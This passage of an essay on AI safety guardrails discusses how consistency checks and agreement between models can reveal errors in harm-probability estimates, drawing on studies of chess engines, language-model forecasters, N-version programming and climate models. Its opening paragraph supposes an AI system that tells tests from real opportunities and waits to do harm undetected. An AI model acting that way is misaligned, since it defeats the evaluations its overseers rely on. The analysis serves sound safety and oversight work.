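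Deliberate harm may leave even fewer signs. A saboteur who expects an investigation after a failed attempt has a reason to wait until she is confident of success. An AI system that could tell a minor test from a real opportunity might do the same. In both cases the record would contain no precursors, so it would look the same as if there were no danger.

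## What does agreement between models, or within one, show?

When a catastrophe has no precursors, engineers have no record to compare the model with. They can still compare the model's answers with one another or with another model's, because neither comparison requires anyone to observe the catastrophe.

### Answers that contradict each other

Probabilities have to obey certain rules whatever the world is like. An explosion that kills someone can't be more likely than an explosion. The probability of an explosion within ten years can't be lower than the probability of one within the first year. And the probability that two events both happen has to match the conditional probability:

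$$P(A\text{ and }B)=P(A)\,P(B\mid A)$$

Suppose engineers ask a model for three probabilities about an action at the chemical plant. The model gives one in a billion for an explosion, one in a million for a power cut during the action, and 0.9 for an explosion if there is a power cut. The probability of a power cut followed by an explosion is then 0.9 in a million. The total probability of an explosion can't be lower than that, but the model's answer is 900 times lower, so at least one of the three answers is wrong.

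The contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong, but it is useful because the network has apparently learned something about power cuts that didn't affect its answer about explosions. The engineers found the contradiction only because someone asked about power cuts. If the third answer had been 0.0001, the three answers would have been consistent and the engineers would have learned nothing.

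Probabilities that come from counting simulated histories automatically obey the rules of probability. If 40 histories in a million contain a power cut, at most 40 can contain both a power cut and an explosion. Checking these rules can therefore expose faults in a network that outputs each probability directly, but not in a simulation's counts. Symmetries can test a simulation too. If the plant's three valves are identical, for example, swapping their labels shouldn't change the harm probability.

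In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used symmetries to test Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who should win. Yet in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). A program that searched for contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random testing. So even a very strong model can make rare but obvious errors, and random testing may miss most of them.

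The researchers also tested two OpenAI language models, GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5, on forecasting questions. They counted an inconsistency as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite were strongly inconsistent in 10.9% of cases, and its conditional probabilities strongly violated Bayes' rule in 58.8%. GPT-3.5 did worse on both, with 52.6% and 68.6%.

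### Does consistency track accuracy?

A forecaster can be consistent and wrong. For example, the plant model that leaves out the power cut can satisfy every rule of probability. Even so, inconsistent forecasters might tend to be less accurate, and *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests whether they are.

They used eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and ten kinds of check. One measure of inconsistency was the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts. For example, if a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election, a bettor can profit whoever wins. They compared these profits with the forecasters' Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). A lower Brier score is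 better, so a positive correlation means that more inconsistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Correlation on questions from forecasting sites | Correlation on questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional and joint probabilities match | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "A and B" fits the probabilities of A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
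| "A or B" fits the probabilities of A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The check on conditional probabilities was the best guide to accuracy, but on news questions, forecasters that did better on the check on opposites tended to be less accurate. This may be partly because some checks are easy to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the check on opposites but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

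Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested a limited selection of forecasters, and that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The questions with known answers were about events over a few months in 2024. A correlation on such questions doesn't show that a consistent model is right about a one-in-a-billion catastrophe.

Their pass mark would also be far too lenient for tiny probabilities. If a model gives an event probability $p$ and its opposite probability $p'$, the guaranteed profit is

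$$V=-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p\,(1-p')}+\sqrt{(1-p)\,p'}\right),$$

and the pair fails if $V$ is at least 0.01. This is roughly the profit when the model gives the event 50% and its opposite 60%. Now suppose a model gives an explosion a probability of one in a billion and no explosion a probability of 99.1%. The second answer implies a 0.9% chance of an explosion, nine million times the first, but $V$ is only about 0.009 and the pair passes. To check harm probabilities, engineers would have to compare the ratio of the two answers.

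### Training a model to be consistent

Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve a forecaster by making it consistent. Their program put several related questions to GPT-4o-mini and adjusted the answers to remove contradictions. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program used, but they didn't reliably become more accurate or do better on other checks. Fluri and colleagues had found something similar when they instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong violations of consistency between opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those between different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

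The plant example shows how a model can become consistent without becoming more accurate. Training could remove the contradiction by raising the probability of an explosion to 0.9 in a million, which would be close to the truth, or by lowering the probability of an explosion during a power cut from 0.9 to 0.001. Both corrections satisfy the rules of probability, so choosing between them requires evidence about the valves.

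Bengio and colleagues propose to train Scientist AI partly by penalizing inconsistent probabilities. This is sensible, since inconsistent answers can't all be right, but it makes passing a consistency check weaker evidence that the model is accurate. Suppose that 80% of accurate models and 20% of inaccurate ones would pass without this training. Someone who starts with even odds that a model is accurate should be 80% confident after it passes. If training raises the pass rates to 99% and 95%, she should be only 51% confident.

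Failing the checks would still be a bad sign. Checks that played no part in training would also be more informative than those that did. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversarial program look for checks that the model is likely to fail.

### When two models share an error

Comparing two separate models can reveal mistakes that checking one model for consistency would miss. But if both omit the same mechanism, they can agree and both be wrong.

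Suppose each of two models has a 0.1 probability of lacking a particular mechanism. If their errors are independent, both lack it with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. If $p$ is the probability for each model and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the general formula is

$$P(\text{both lack it})=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p).$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both models lack the mechanism is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, more than five times the 0.01 for independent models. If one model lacks the mechanism, the other has a 55% chance of lacking it too.

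Suppose the engineers initially give a 10% chance that the plant has a mechanism that raises the probability of harm from one in a billion to one in a million. A model that includes the mechanism gives the right probability whether or not the plant has it, while a model that lacks the mechanism always gives one in a billion.

| Models that give one in a billion | Chance that the mechanism exists | Average harm probability |
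|---|---|---|
| None consulted yet | 10% | 101 in a billion |
| One | 1.1% | 12 in a billion |
| Two, with errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.61% | 7 in a billion |
| Two, with independent errors | 0.11% | 2 in a billion |

The second model lowers the average by a factor of almost six if its errors are independent of the first model's, but by less than half if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. A copy of the first model wouldn't lower the average at all.

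Adding more models may not help much either. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all the builders work from the same list of hazards, and that otherwise they make mistakes independently. The correlation between any two models' errors is again 0.5. The probability that every model lacks the mechanism would then be about 5%, whether there are ten models or a thousand. If the errors were fully independent, the probability for ten models would be one in 10 billion.

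### Programs that failed together

Software engineers once hoped to get very high reliability by having several people write the same program separately and taking a vote among the outputs. This method, called N-version programming, relies on the programs failing on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

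Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a program they had tested much more heavily.

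Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many. In two of them, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. Several others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the possible arrangements. The shared faults affected programs from both universities, and the researchers didn't think the specification was to blame. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make the same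 mistakes there.

Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original paper's conclusion was limited to one small program. It claimed only that using several versions may help less than it would if their failures were independent, not that it is useless.

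If two programs each fail independently once in 32,000 cases, they fail together about once in a billion. By the rule of three, engineers could support each program's failure rate with about 95,000 successful tests, but showing directly that the programs fail together no more than once in a billion would take about three billion. For this reason, Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high. They also think the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

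### Shared errors in language models

Cost was a major obstacle to N-version programming, but language models have made it much cheaper to produce many versions of a program. People have started experimenting with this, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). People could also ask several language models for a harm probability and treat their agreement as a check. The usefulness of both approaches depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

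In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In another dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

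Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture had more errors in common. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would make the same mistakes more often than random choice predicts. A mistake in the answer key would also make two models look wrong together when both were right, and this would affect accurate models most. So the numbers probably overstate how much of the models' shared error comes from how people built them. For someone who relies on the models' agreement, though, it makes little difference whether a shared error comes from training or from a tempting wrong answer.

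Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the models agree, accounting for the probabilities they give each answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. A value of 0 means the models agree only as often as independent models would. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the trend.

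They also found that shared errors distort how models grade one another. One judge, the largest Qwen2.5 model in the study, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher grades, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

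These studies tested models that are now old, and they used exam questions rather than harm probabilities. But if the trend has continued, models have become less useful for checking one another in this respect as they have improved.

### Philosophers on agreement between climate models

Philosophers have argued about the same problem in climate science, where researchers run many models of the same climate. In *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker (2011) asked whether agreement between the models of the time made a prediction likely to be true, justified significantly more confidence in it, or made scientists' claims to have evidence more secure. She found that the arguments she examined did not establish any of these.

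Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, replies that agreement needs very little independence to count as evidence. He starts from a general formula for how strongly several results favor a hypothesis $h$ over its denial. For two results, it is

$$\frac{P(e_1,e_2\mid h)}{P(e_1,e_2\mid \text{not }h)}=\frac{S_h}{S_{\text{not }h}}\times r_1\times r_2,$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are how many times more probable each result is if $h$ is true than if it is false. The two $S$ terms measure how much more often the results occur together than they would if they were independent.

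In the chemical plant, let $h$ be the hypothesis that the dangerous mechanism doesn't exist. If $h$ is true, every model gives a probability of one in a billion. If $h$ is false, a model gives this answer only if it lacks the mechanism, and the probability that it does is 0.1. Each $r$ is therefore 10, and their product is 100. With a correlation of 0.5, the correction for shared errors is 1/5.5, so the two answers together favor $h$ by a factor of about 18, compared with 10 for one answer alone.

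Dethier is right that agreement between models with correlated errors can still be evidence. But two identical copies of a model would also meet his condition. Their agreement would favor the hypothesis $h$ by a factor of 10, all of it from the first copy. Meeting the condition shows that the models together support $h$, but not how much the second model adds.

He also requires each model's result to be more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. He argues that a climate model would fail this requirement only if it were worse than a coin flip at yes-or-no questions. That may be reasonable for global warming, but catastrophe models can fail in another way. A model known to lack the mechanism gives a probability of one in a billion whether or not the mechanism exists, so its $r$ is exactly 1 and its agreement provides no evidence.

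Dethier thinks agreement also has a different weakness, because it can't help scientists choose between overlapping answers. If every model predicts that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air will warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5°C, their agreement may support that range over the claim that the warming will fall outside it, but not over a range of 2 to 5°C. A guardrail avoids this problem when it only has to decide whether the harm probability is below a threshold, since the two possible answers don't overlap.

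### Using disagreement

If one model gives a harm probability of one in a billion and another gives one in a million for the same action and situation, at least one of them is wrong, however similar the models are. But agreement between models is evidence that they are right only to the extent that they could have made different mistakes.

Disagreement also helps engineers decide what to measure. Suppose both models put the probability of a power cut at one in a million, but one gives a 0.9 probability of an explosion during a power cut and the other gives 0.0001. Testing the valves without power would quickly show which model is more accurate.

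Evaluators should compare the models' intermediate predictions even if the final numbers match, because different errors can produce the same final number. For example, the heat-wave emulator tested with AI+RES matched the physics-based simulator at one return period and was wrong at others.

Voting is a poor way to settle a disagreement about a missing mechanism, because nine models that lack the mechanism will outvote the one that contains it. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that used disagreement as an alarm instead. On the Airbus A310, two programs helped control the flaps and slats on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much for too long. The crew could still land safely using backup procedures. On a Swedish railway, signals turned red if two programs gave different results.

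A guardrail could block an action if any of its models gave a harm probability above the threshold. Like using the highest estimate among several theories, this would block more actions that are safe. If ten models each raised a false alarm on 1% of safe actions, independently of one another, the guardrail would block nearly 10% of safe actions.

### Making models more independent

The student programs show that hiring separate teams isn't enough. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers make their designs different on purpose, by looking for causes that could disable several parts at once and changing the designs to remove them. For world models, this would mean finding out what the models share, such as training data, simulators or lists of hazards, and changing it in one of them.

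Changing only a model's form may do little to vary its mistakes. Goel and colleagues report that a different neural network architecture may not be enough to make language models' mistakes more varied. In an earlier software experiment, programmers received specifications in three languages, but one person had written all three, so Knight and Leveson considered them independent only in syntax. In another project, developers wrote two specifications independently and found faults in them by comparing them before anyone wrote the programs. Two teams could likewise list hazards independently and compare the lists before they build their models.

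Engineers can also measure how often the models make the same mistakes. They could collect 100 accidents that happened after both models' training data ended, describe each situation as it was beforehand, and check whether each model gives a reasonable probability to the way the accident actually happened. If each model misses 10 of the accidents, both should miss about one of the same accidents if their errors are independent, and five or six if the correlation is 0.5. The result would apply only to similar accidents. All the models are more likely to lack a mechanism if it has never caused an accident and nobody has thought of it.
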